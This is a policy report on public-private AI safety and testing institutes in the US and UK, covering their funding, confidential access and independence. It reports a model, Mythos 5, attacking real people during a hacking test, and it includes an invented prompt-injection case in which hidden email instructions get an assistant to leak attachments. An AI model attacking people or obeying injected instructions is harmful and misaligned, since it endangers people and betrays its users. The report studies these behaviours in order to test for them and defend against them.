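# Public-private institutes that turn AI safety research into practice: funding, confidential industry input and independence

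## What a translational institute does and the three questions it must settle

A translational institute turns research findings into methods, tools or guidance that practitioners can use. In artificial intelligence, the findings concern how AI systems fail and how to prevent those failures. The practitioners include the companies that build AI models, the businesses and public agencies that use them, and the officials who must approve purchases. The goal is trustworthy AI, meaning AI that can be shown with evidence to be safe, secure, reliable and fair. Assurance means testing an AI system and giving others justified confidence in the result.

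Governments in the United States, Britain, France and Singapore have all backed bodies that do some of this work. These bodies depend on AI companies for money, engineers, realistic problems or access to models that outsiders cannot otherwise examine. This makes them hard to design, because an institute that shuts companies out may produce tests nobody uses, while one that relies on them too heavily risks capture, meaning that it serves the companies instead of the public.

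### From the laboratory bench to AI

The word "translational" comes from medicine. In 1992 the US National Cancer Institute set up research programmes to carry laboratory findings to patients faster, and the label spread from cancer journals to the rest of medicine, as *Beyond Bench and Bedside* (van der Laan and Boenink, 2012) recounts. Translation became a higher policy priority in 2003, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a "Roadmap" for turning discoveries into better health. This was partly out of disappointment that the Human Genome Project had cost a great deal without bringing the promised changes in health care. The NIH now has a centre for the subject, the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS). Its *About Translational Science* defines translation broadly, as turning observations in laboratories, clinics and communities into treatments,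 diagnostic tests or changes of behaviour that make people healthier.

Medical research has more than one gap to cross before it benefits patients. *A snapshot of translational research funded by the National Institutes of Health* credits the basic division into T1 and T2 to a 2000 roundtable at the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. T1 runs from an understanding of disease to a new treatment or diagnostic and its first tests in humans. T2, in the wording that *Assessment of risk of bias in translational science* quotes, runs from clinical studies "into everyday clinical practice and health decision making". A treatment that succeeds at T1 may still fail at T2. Van der Laan and Boenink read 107 medical articles with "translational" in the title and found that most dealt with the narrow, T1 sort of gap. Some of these articles cited benefits to patients as their justification, although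 only the later work could deliver those benefits.

They had two further criticisms that also apply to AI. Many researchers saw translation as a one-way process from laboratory to clinic, but knowledge also has to travel back from practice. Part of the gap also came from the research itself, such as animal models that represent human disease poorly, and extra funding for the later steps cannot fix unusable findings.

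How long translation takes is less certain than the often-quoted figure of 17 years suggests. Several studies report that lag between medical research and practice, but *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that they measured different parts of the process. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found few of them comparable. The figure is therefore unreliable for medicine and provides no basis for estimating the lag in AI.

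AI has gaps of both sorts. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes researchers who assume they can inspect the data and the model, while operators of real systems often depend on a vendor who controls both. It also describes principles, such as robustness and human oversight, that nobody has turned into procedures an operator could carry out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, much of the problem lies at the T2 end, and publishing more papers won't solve that part.

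### One finding on its way into a contract

An invented example shows what the work involves. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. Defences against it are among the Singapore Consensus's priorities for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Suppose a university group publishes a paper on an AI assistant that manages email. The group sent the assistant messages with hidden instructions to forward confidential attachments to a stranger, and it obeyed in 60 of 200 attempts (30%).

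The finding is not yet a repeatable test, because the group wrote its attacks by hand, tried one version of one product, and judged success by eye. To make it repeatable, institute staff standardize the emails, the hidden orders and the definition of success (the attachment leaves the mailbox). They also measure how much ordinary work the assistant still completes, because an assistant that refuses to open any email would otherwise get a perfect score. If the attempts are independent, 60 successes in 200 give a rate of 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so a rival product that failed 26% of the time might be no better. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,000 attempts. A second laboratory then repeats the test to see whether it gets the same result.

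The next step is a shared testbed, a simulated office with a mail server, calendars and files, into which any company can plug its own assistant. Somebody has to build it and do the more tedious work of keeping it current as attackers change their methods. The institute also keeps some attacks secret so that developers cannot simply train their products to pass. The best source of new attacks is the companies' own record of what has gone wrong. Van der Laan and Boenink found that the production-line picture leaves out this flow of information from practice back to research.

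Besides test scores, a hospital needs written guidance on which permissions to withhold from an assistant that reads mail from strangers, which actions need a human's approval and how often to test again. Finally, a buyer, perhaps a government department, writes a purchasing requirement that suppliers report their score on the shared test, stay under a stated failure rate and repeat the test after every model update. The acceptable rate depends on how much a leaked file would harm the buyer, so setting it is no longer a scientific matter. The institute can supply the measurement, but only someone with a budget or legal authority can make suppliers act on it.

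### Why nobody pays for the middle

Universities are good at the first step but have little reason to take the next ones. At a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Transforming Research and Higher Education Institutions in the Next 75 Years* (2023), Geraldine Richmond, then an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, complained that judging research by publications and citations discourages people from working on practical solutions. Mark Fishman of Harvard added that universities and companies each guard their intellectual property, so lawyers and technology-transfer offices handle exchanges that scientists could have handled themselves. Speakers called the resulting gap the "valley of death". In the email example, a young researcher gets very little academic credit for rerunning another group's test and even less for maintaining a simulated mail server.

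Companies have the engineers to build safety tests, but they cannot keep most of the benefit. If a firm shares a good test, its rivals can use it without building their own. If the firm keeps the test private, customers cannot check the score it reports. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues that companies will fix failures their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, but will neglect costly research with no early return and failures for which no single firm is clearly liable.

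What companies publish provides some evidence for this. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes models more helpful to customers, and none were about safety among interacting AI systems. The count is more than two years old and omits unpublished work, so it is a poor guide to what the companies study today. But it fits the paper's account of the companies' incentives, which are reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product.

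A joint institute lets companies share the cost of testing. Much of this work is precompetitive research, which rivals do together because none expects to gain an advantage by doing it alone. Five companies can jointly pay for one simulated office instead of each building their own. They also get a common method, so customers who ask about prompt injection get answers based on the same test, and a score from an outside body is more credible than one from a vendor's sales department. In Kraprayoon's proposed consortium, companies would contribute model access and computing credits. In return, they would get government-funded researchers working on their deployment problems, shared rights in the results and early access to new security methods.

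Companies also benefit from seeing draft standards early, because they can prepare for them. This benefit is more awkward, since a company can also argue for a standard that its product already meets. According to the Singapore Consensus, shared safety research often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". That seems right for building the test, but less so for publishing scores, because scores rank products.

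### Technical bodies without regulatory power

AI safety institutes are the closest existing equivalent to a translational institute for AI. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in early 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They do research, help to develop standards, and bring governments, companies and academics together. All three activities centre on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The mix of activities varies between institutes. Japan's said at the outset that it would not do its own research and development and planned to draw on evaluations from abroad.

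The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" in its founding statement and listed research, testing and guidance among its joint tasks. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and describes the testing part of translation quite well.

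These institutes are not regulators, so they cannot order a company to delay a release or punish it for refusing, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it, therefore requires the developer's agreement. The August 2026 US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

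Araujo and colleagues see advantages in separating testing from regulation. A small expert body with no power to punish can move quickly, stay out of political fights and talk candidly with companies, while a separate regulator enforces the rules. They also report worries that closeness to companies may soften oversight and that a friendly voluntary arrangement may reduce support for legislation. An agency that both tests and regulates, as the European Union's AI Office does, might write technically better rules. Separating the roles removes one reason for companies to court the institute, but the institute still has reason to court them because it cannot get access to their models any other way.

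### Who pays, what firms disclose, who controls the agenda

Any such body has to settle three questions, and the answer to one constrains the others.

One of the three questions is who pays for the institute. A legislature can fund it, firms can fund it through fees or a levy (a compulsory payment set by law), or the two can share the cost. A legislature may withdraw its money at the next budget, and firms may expect something in return for theirs.

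One question is what firms disclose. The quality of the institute's tests is limited by what it knows about real systems and their failures, and much of that knowledge is proprietary, meaning that firms keep it secret for commercial advantage.

The institute must settle who controls its agenda, which covers what it studies, how it does so and what it publishes. A firm's engineers often know best which problems matter, so excluding them has drawbacks, but letting them choose also has drawbacks.

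A company that gives an institute no money can still steer it if the institute depends on the company's model. The institute can replace one funder with another, but only the company can grant access to its own unreleased system. An institute that takes no money from the company may therefore be just as dependent on it as one that does.

### A ladder of disclosure

Disclosure comes in degrees. The table sets them out from the least revealing to the most.

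| What the firm provides | What an outsider can check | What it costs the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents, such as safety policies and model reports | Whether the firm has made a commitment, and whether its statements are consistent | Little, since the firm chooses the wording |
| Aggregate figures, such as successful injections per million sessions | Trends over time, and comparisons between firms if all count alike | Clues about usage, and some embarrassment |
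| Anonymised incident reports | How failures happen, and whether several firms share a weakness | Staff time, legal exposure, and the risk that someone guesses the source |
| Access to a running model | How the system behaves on tests the firm did not choose | Unwelcome findings, and early exposure of an unreleased product |
| Weights and internal research | How the model works inside, how it stands up to stronger attacks, and whether the firm's private findings match its public claims | The risk of losing its most valuable secrets |

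Auditors have "black-box" access when they can put questions to a running model and see its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat this as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. They see a drawback to stronger access, which is that it brings an auditor with enough resources closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

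"White-box" access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the weights let auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model's workings more thoroughly and retrain it to see what changes. "Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might include some internal signals and the ability to retrain the model on chosen data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that even grey-box access can expose details of a model's design.

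The levels of access don't form a neat ladder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats internal research and company records, which auditors call "outside-the-box" material, as separate from other kinds of access, because an auditor can have a model's weights without knowing what the firm's own tests found. Access also depends on a party's position, and for some questions the customer is a better source than the developer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) contrasts the business that deployed an assistant, which may hold its logs, its instructions and a trace of its actions after an incident, with an outside regulator, which starts with only the inputs and outputs.

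An institute does not always need the highest level of access. The email test requires a running assistant and a steady supply of incident reports. Model weights would help in searching for stronger attacks, but most of the guidance could be written without them. Companies are more likely to agree when the institute asks for less, and the institute then holds fewer secrets that could leak.

### Where a sponsor can push

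A sponsor, whether it gives money or access, can influence the institute's work through the choice of topic, the study design, access to data, interpretation, publication, staffing and the threat to withdraw. Suppose the sponsor sells the email assistant. It might suggest that the institute begin with attacks hidden in web pages, which its product handles well. That would delay work on the email problem without anyone having to falsify anything. If the institute studies email, the sponsor can argue for a design that uses only well-known attacks, which its engineers have already blocked. Design was also at issue in the NIH's trial of moderate drinking, which alcohol companies helped to fund.

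A company can also influence the work less visibly, through the data it controls. It chooses which incident reports to hand over and which version of the model to connect, and *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside access to leading systems still depends on the developer's discretion. Wording matters too, because the same result can be reported as "the assistant resisted 70% of attacks" or "nearly one attack in three stole a file".

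Decisions about publication are harder to judge from outside because some reasons for withholding results are good. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it, but also that firms may hold back safety results to keep an edge over competitors. A company that wants a finding deleted will naturally cite the risk of helping attackers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four set levels of disclosure for research claims, which would at least let people argue about a general rule instead of each individual finding. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report of a fight over how much of the AI industry's independent reviews should become public.

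Staffing affects an institute's independence because most people qualified to test advanced models are also qualified to build them. An institute may borrow engineers from a sponsor, and its own researchers may hope to work there later. Public funding protects an institute from companies but leaves it exposed to the government, which can influence it through staffing and lines of command. Officials at the US centre in the Commerce Department have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

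The threat to withdraw strengthens a sponsor's other forms of influence, even if the sponsor never states it. If one company supplies half the budget, or the only copy of the model being tested, the director can work out what the institute would lose by publishing an unwelcome report. An institute with several funders can survive losing one. Losing access to a model is worse for an institute with no legal power to demand it back.

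## The US AI safety consortium and its successor centre in the Commerce Department

The United States put its AI institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. The government announced the US AI Safety Institute at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. A day later NIST invited organisations to join a supporting consortium, which NIST (2023) called "a core element" of the institute. Both were part of NIST's response to an executive order from President Biden. The order assigned the agency tasks that included developing guidance on watermarking AI-made content, benchmarks for auditing AI systems' capabilities, and environments for testing them.

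Any organisation with something to contribute could apply. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed four kinds of contribution: expertise, in fields from red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) to economic analysis; models, data or products; infrastructure for joint projects; and space for visiting researchers and meetings. NIST chose members from the complete applications, first come, first served. It received more than 600 letters of interest in 75 days, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The consortium had over 200 members by February 2024 and over 280 by March 2025. VentureBeat named Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among the early members, alongside universities, civil society groups and state and local governments.

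First-come selection makes favouritism harder, but it also leaves the balance of members to chance. The notice reserved no places for independent researchers or people affected by AI systems.

Members reportedly paid an annual fee of $1,000. At that rate, 280 members would bring in $280,000 a year, which might pay for a couple of government scientists, so no member could buy much influence with the fee. A member that wanted influence would get it by sending engineers to meetings and supplying data a project needed, which large companies can do more easily than university departments.

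### What the research agreement allows

Each member had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the US contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside parties. Congress authorised these agreements in 1986, mainly to get government inventions into commercial use. The rules are in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, which NIST cited as its authority in the founding notice. To illustrate the rules, suppose the company selling the invented email assistant from the previous section signs a CRADA with NIST to build a test for prompt injection.

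The two sides first agree on what each will contribute. The company may provide staff, services, equipment, facilities, intellectual property and money. NIST may provide all of these except money, so it can assign its scientists to the project and run the test on its own computers. This restriction keeps a CRADA distinct from a purchase or a grant, for which federal agencies have to follow separate rules, often including open competition. Without it, an agency could avoid those rules by calling a payment to a favoured firm a collaboration.

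The ban on funding partners is a drawback for a translational institute. A university group may have the best ideas for a test but no budget to maintain it. Under a CRADA, NIST can offer that group staff and computers but can't pay salaries, whereas a big AI company can easily spare three engineers. Over time, the people doing the work will tend to be those whose employers can afford to donate their time.

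Rights to an invention depend on who makes it. If the company's engineers develop a new filter against injected instructions on their own, the company may keep the patent, and it normally gives the government a free licence to use the invention. If a NIST scientist invents the filter, alone or with the company's engineers, NIST must offer the company the option of an exclusive licence in a field they have agreed beforehand, such as email software. The government again keeps a free licence for its own purposes. If there are several partners, NIST must offer them licensing rights that together equal what a single partner would have had. These terms suit a new alloy or a medical device better than a safety test, which has little value unless everyone can run it, so companies probably did not join the AI consortium for the patents.

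The law treats two classes of confidential information differently. If the company gives NIST its log of attempted attacks, and the log is a trade secret or confidential commercial information, the CRADA statute prohibits NIST from disclosing it, with no end date. This prohibition is in addition to an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, for confidential business information that the government obtains from outside.

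The project also creates new information. NIST's scientists might test the assistant and find that it obeys 30% of the hidden instructions. Because the government helped to produce that number, the ordinary exemption would not clearly cover it. The CRADA statute allows the laboratory to withhold such a result for up to five years after it is produced, provided that it would have counted as confidential if it had come from the company. A failure rate measured in March 2026 could therefore stay secret until March 2031, by which time the product would be long out of date. The laboratory does not have to withhold the result, but the company can ask for this protection while negotiating the agreement, before anyone knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

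### Secrets in a room full of rivals

These rules protect a company's information from public records requests but do much less to protect it from other consortium members. Those members may include the company's closest competitors, which are a greater concern for an AI developer than records requests.

NIST did not print the consortium's template agreement in the founding notice but offered it to qualifying applicants. The notice suggests an open forum. In it, NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters, warned that it would not treat anything in them as proprietary, and promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Under NIST's agreement for another of its consortia, "no Proprietary Information will be exchanged between the Parties". In that consortium, a steering committee helps plan the research, while NIST's consortium manager has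 the final say in all decisions.

If the AI consortium's agreement follows that model, its members can advise on the agenda but cannot set it, and they share only what they would let a competitor read. That would be a sensible rule for 280 organisations, but it would keep the consortium near the bottom of the ladder of disclosure. Members would share general expertise and harmless data, but not the incident logs and unreleased models from which the consortium would learn most.

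NIST has other ways to obtain confidential material. For ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, it drew up the *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data*, which covers software, access credentials and AI-generated data. NIST signs each agreement with a single provider, under its general research powers instead of the CRADA statute.

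### Testing agreements with single companies

The institute took the same approach to advanced models, announcing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. These voluntary agreements did not prevent public reporting. The institute and its British counterpart published reports on their pre-deployment tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

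On 5 May 2026 the institute's successor, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for pre-deployment evaluations and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A model that has learned to refuse questions about chemical weapons, for example, may still have the knowledge, so testers who get only refusals learn how good the safeguard is, but not what someone could extract by breaking it.

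The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The companies had signed the original agreements with a technical body the year before, under the previous administration.

The consortium and the testing agreements differ in almost every respect that matters for independence. The consortium has hundreds of members, covers a wide range of subjects and probably receives little confidential information. The testing agreements involve only five companies and concentrate on national security, but they give government staff access that no ordinary customer gets. Universities and civil society groups could join the consortium, but they are not parties to the testing agreements, through which the government learns most about the leading models. They depend on the centre to publish what it finds.

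### What the consortium produced

It is difficult to name a finished test or tool that companies use because of the consortium. NIST gave it nine areas of work, including guidelines for industry, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, test environments, red-teaming methods and guidance on the skills AI workers need. The consortium's members first met in person in December 2024, more than a year after the call for members, to review progress and plan further work. As of March 2025, NIST's page on the consortium described the areas of work and the meeting, but no completed product.

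The lack of work credited to the consortium is weak evidence of failure. NIST issues guidance under its own name, and an engineer's comments on a draft leave no visible trace in the final document, so the consortium may have improved several documents without getting credit. But a legislature deciding whether to fund a similar body would want to know which tests exist because of the consortium, and the public record does not make that clear.

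In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "Safety" from the title, and reopened it to new members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* placed the change within a wider shift in approach under President Trump. NIST told applicants that much of the earlier work would continue, with more attention to measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". ANSI (2026), the private body that coordinates US standards, listed task groups on evaluation methods, documentation for AI systems, bias and other limitations of generative AI, and chemical and biological security. NIST described the chemical and biological group as "restarting", which implies that it had lapsed.

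New members still sign a CRADA. Existing ones did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

In March 2025 NIST sent the consortium's members a revised agreement, which Wired reported in a story that EMEA Tribune reposted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The founding notice had listed "AI Safety", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness" among the skills that members might bring. The revision removed all three phrases and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed work on tracing the origin of digital content and labelling content made by AI. The effect on daily research is unclear, since scientists can often continue the same project under a new description, and a task group on bias survived into 2026. Even so, hundreds of organisations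 had joined to work on one list of subjects, and a new administration replaced that list about sixteen months later.

### Three names in three years

The institute looked fragile at the start of 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and in February Fortune (2025) discussed possible deep cuts at the institute, but noted that Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing. The institute survived, and on 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but also said that the centre would keep commercial AI secure.

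The centre's mission changed along with its name. SSTI reported at the time that the Commerce Department had made the centre industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. The 2023 notice had referred to "safe and trustworthy" AI and included research on how people make sense of AI in different settings. The new mission focused on voluntary standards, security and agreements with developers.

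The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name appears to come from an executive order of 29 September 2026, signed after a White House summit with technology executives, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, so the centre was probably renamed in the two weeks between. The order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and attaches the new term to it (Inside the Suits, 2026, *The government stops saying AI*), so the name does not mean that the centre now studies only machines more capable than people.

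The centre's tasks hardly changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the point-of-contact role and voluntary agreements from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models.

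The centre must also represent the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is hard to reconcile with its other tasks. An evaluator with that job has a reason to be careful about publishing evidence that an American model is dangerous, because a foreign regulator could quote it. This conflict is part of the centre's instructions and exists even if no company asks for such caution.

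### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The centre receives $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much. The money comes from the government, so the centre doesn't depend on companies for its budget, but $10 million is too little to compete well with them for staff. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may have respectable reasons for wanting this, since a favourable report is more credible when the tester is competent and well funded. It is still slightly uncomfortable for a company to lobby for the budget of the centre that evaluates it.

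The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

NIST set up the centre under its general powers in response to President Biden's executive order, and no founding statute defined its duties, its leadership or what it must publish. This arrangement helped the centre survive the revocation of Biden's order, but it also meant that a commerce secretary could change its name and mission with an announcement. The latest renaming suggests that its legal basis is much the same, despite plans to enlarge it.

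Its reporting lines have also changed. According to an account in The Information, a news site, which Reuters summarised in October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre around April 2026. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same account, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. In November the Associated Press reported an informal line to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two accounts are consistent, but neither includes a public document showing who now reports to whom.

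### Is the government a bigger threat than the companies?

Companies provide almost none of the American centre's budget, but the government has intervened repeatedly. This makes the centre a good test of whether political control can do as much harm to a public-private institute as company money, which debates about these institutes tend to focus on.

The administration rewrote the consortium's priorities, changed the centre's mission, renegotiated its agreements and went through two directors within months. It may also have stopped the centre from publishing. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading AI models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

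The halt was not complete. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. The exception may look suspicious because it concerns a foreign competitor, but it may have an innocent explanation. Z.ai published the model's weights, so anyone can download and test it, and the centre needed no confidential agreement and had no company secrets to protect. One assessment isn't enough to show which explanation is right. If the centre kept publishing reports on Chinese models but none on American ones, that would be harder to excuse, since it published results on American models in 2024.

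There is no comparable list of company interventions. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, but they did not describe a case where this had happened. On the visible evidence, politics has affected the centre's independence more than industry has.

The comparison is a little unfair because political interference is easier to see. A government usually has to announce a change to an agency's mission, but outsiders may never hear that a company declined to connect its newest model, or connected it a week before release, too late for a thorough test. Five companies have signed agreements, but outsiders can't tell from that number how early testers got access or how much they could do with it.

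The two kinds of influence can also work together. Companies that want gentler testing can bypass the centre's scientists by persuading the White House, and moving the centre closer to the White House makes this easier. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. An administration that prefers self-policing and controls the only federal centre that tests these models for safety could weaken outside scrutiny without any company asking it to.

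### The case for keeping the centre close

There are serious arguments for directing the centre closely. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. This is plausible. The centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and if a test suggests that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, the finding is of little use if it stays within a standards agency. Somebody has to tell the intelligence agencies, speak to the company and decide what to do, perhaps within days.

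Some people told the Associated Press that a place closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The centre has $10 million and an acting director, so it could benefit from both. The change might also improve access, because companies may be less willing to ignore a request from the White House than one from NIST. The number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five under the present administration, so stronger political control has at least not driven companies away.

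Officials with access to intelligence may also be better able than the centre's scientists to judge when a report is too dangerous to publish, for example one on biological weapons.

Democratic accountability is also a reason for the government to set the centre's priorities. An elected government that thinks cyberattacks deserve more attention than unfair hiring software is entitled to move public money accordingly. The centre's measurement scientists are unelected, and without a statute authorising them to choose its priorities, they would struggle to justify doing so.

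The argument from accountability works only if Congress and the public can find out what the government is doing, and so far they have had trouble doing so. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for records about the testing framework. The administration reached an agreement with the group that month but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in a letter that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her letter concerns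 the whole department and comes from the opposition party, so it is not specific evidence about the AI centre, but it suggests that members of Congress who ask why the centre stopped publishing might wait a long time for an answer.

The White House uses ordinary political authority when it tells the centre to test for biological risks first, but telling it to delay a finding because the finding embarrasses an American company would be capture. The two kinds of instruction are hard to tell apart when the centre reports to the White House informally, because there may be no written record for an inspector, a court or a later Congress to read.

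The Associated Press story compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets safety standards. That agency also belongs to a department run by a political appointee, and presidents change its priorities. But Congress established it by law, and car buyers can look up its crash-test results for both American and foreign manufacturers' models. Political direction of the AI centre would be less worrying if the centre, too, had a legal duty to publish its results, with stated exceptions for dangerous details and genuine trade secrets.

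## The UK AI Security Institute: voluntary access and a research fund with company money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than the American centre and, until the summer of 2026, had a steadier relationship with the companies whose models it tests. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in February 2025. It is a directorate of a government department, not a separate organisation. Its staff are civil servants, its director answers to ministers, and no act of Parliament defines its duties or guarantees its budget.

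Taxpayers fund that budget, which is about eight times the American centre's, or roughly $80 million a year. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced ("frontier") models. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has attracted top engineers despite paying less than the private sector, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

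The institute used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 21 July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap that department and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and AI adoption in the civil service, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The institute's parent department therefore has a reason to dislike bad news about models that its own officials want to use. The old department had a similar conflict because it promoted the AI industry. But the institute is now closer to the prime minister, much as the American centre has moved closer to the White House.

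### What testers receive and who decides on publication

The institute works with developers by agreement. The UK government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Both combine cooperation on security research with plans to use the company's models in public services, so the government wants to both test and deploy the same company's models. AISI has since announced a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Memoranda of this kind only record intentions, so the government cannot sue a company that fails to supply a model.

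The institute's testers get access to a running model before the public does, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In a 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, they worked without the safeguards against hacking that the company puts on general releases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). However, when the institute launched its research fund in July 2025, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that its testers had no direct access to the models' weights or training data. This puts the institute at "access to a running model" on the ladder of disclosure. City AM added that the tests do not formally certify that a model is safe.

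Developers therefore keep their most valuable secrets. Outsiders also know little about the tests, including how many days the staff had with a model or which version they saw.

The institute writes and publishes its own reports, and at least one of them was awkward for a company. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during one of the institute's hacking tests. The researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They named the model and reported similar results for models from other companies.

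An institute that had given companies a veto would be unlikely to publish that. But this was a fairly easy case, because the incident had affected people outside the institute and could hardly have been kept secret, and Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. A better test of the institute's independence would be a damaging result that only it and the company knew about, and that the company wanted to keep quiet. Outsiders can't see whether companies ask for changes to drafts. A minister could also, in principle, overrule the institute's director, because the institute is part of a government department.

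### The interruption of September and October 2026

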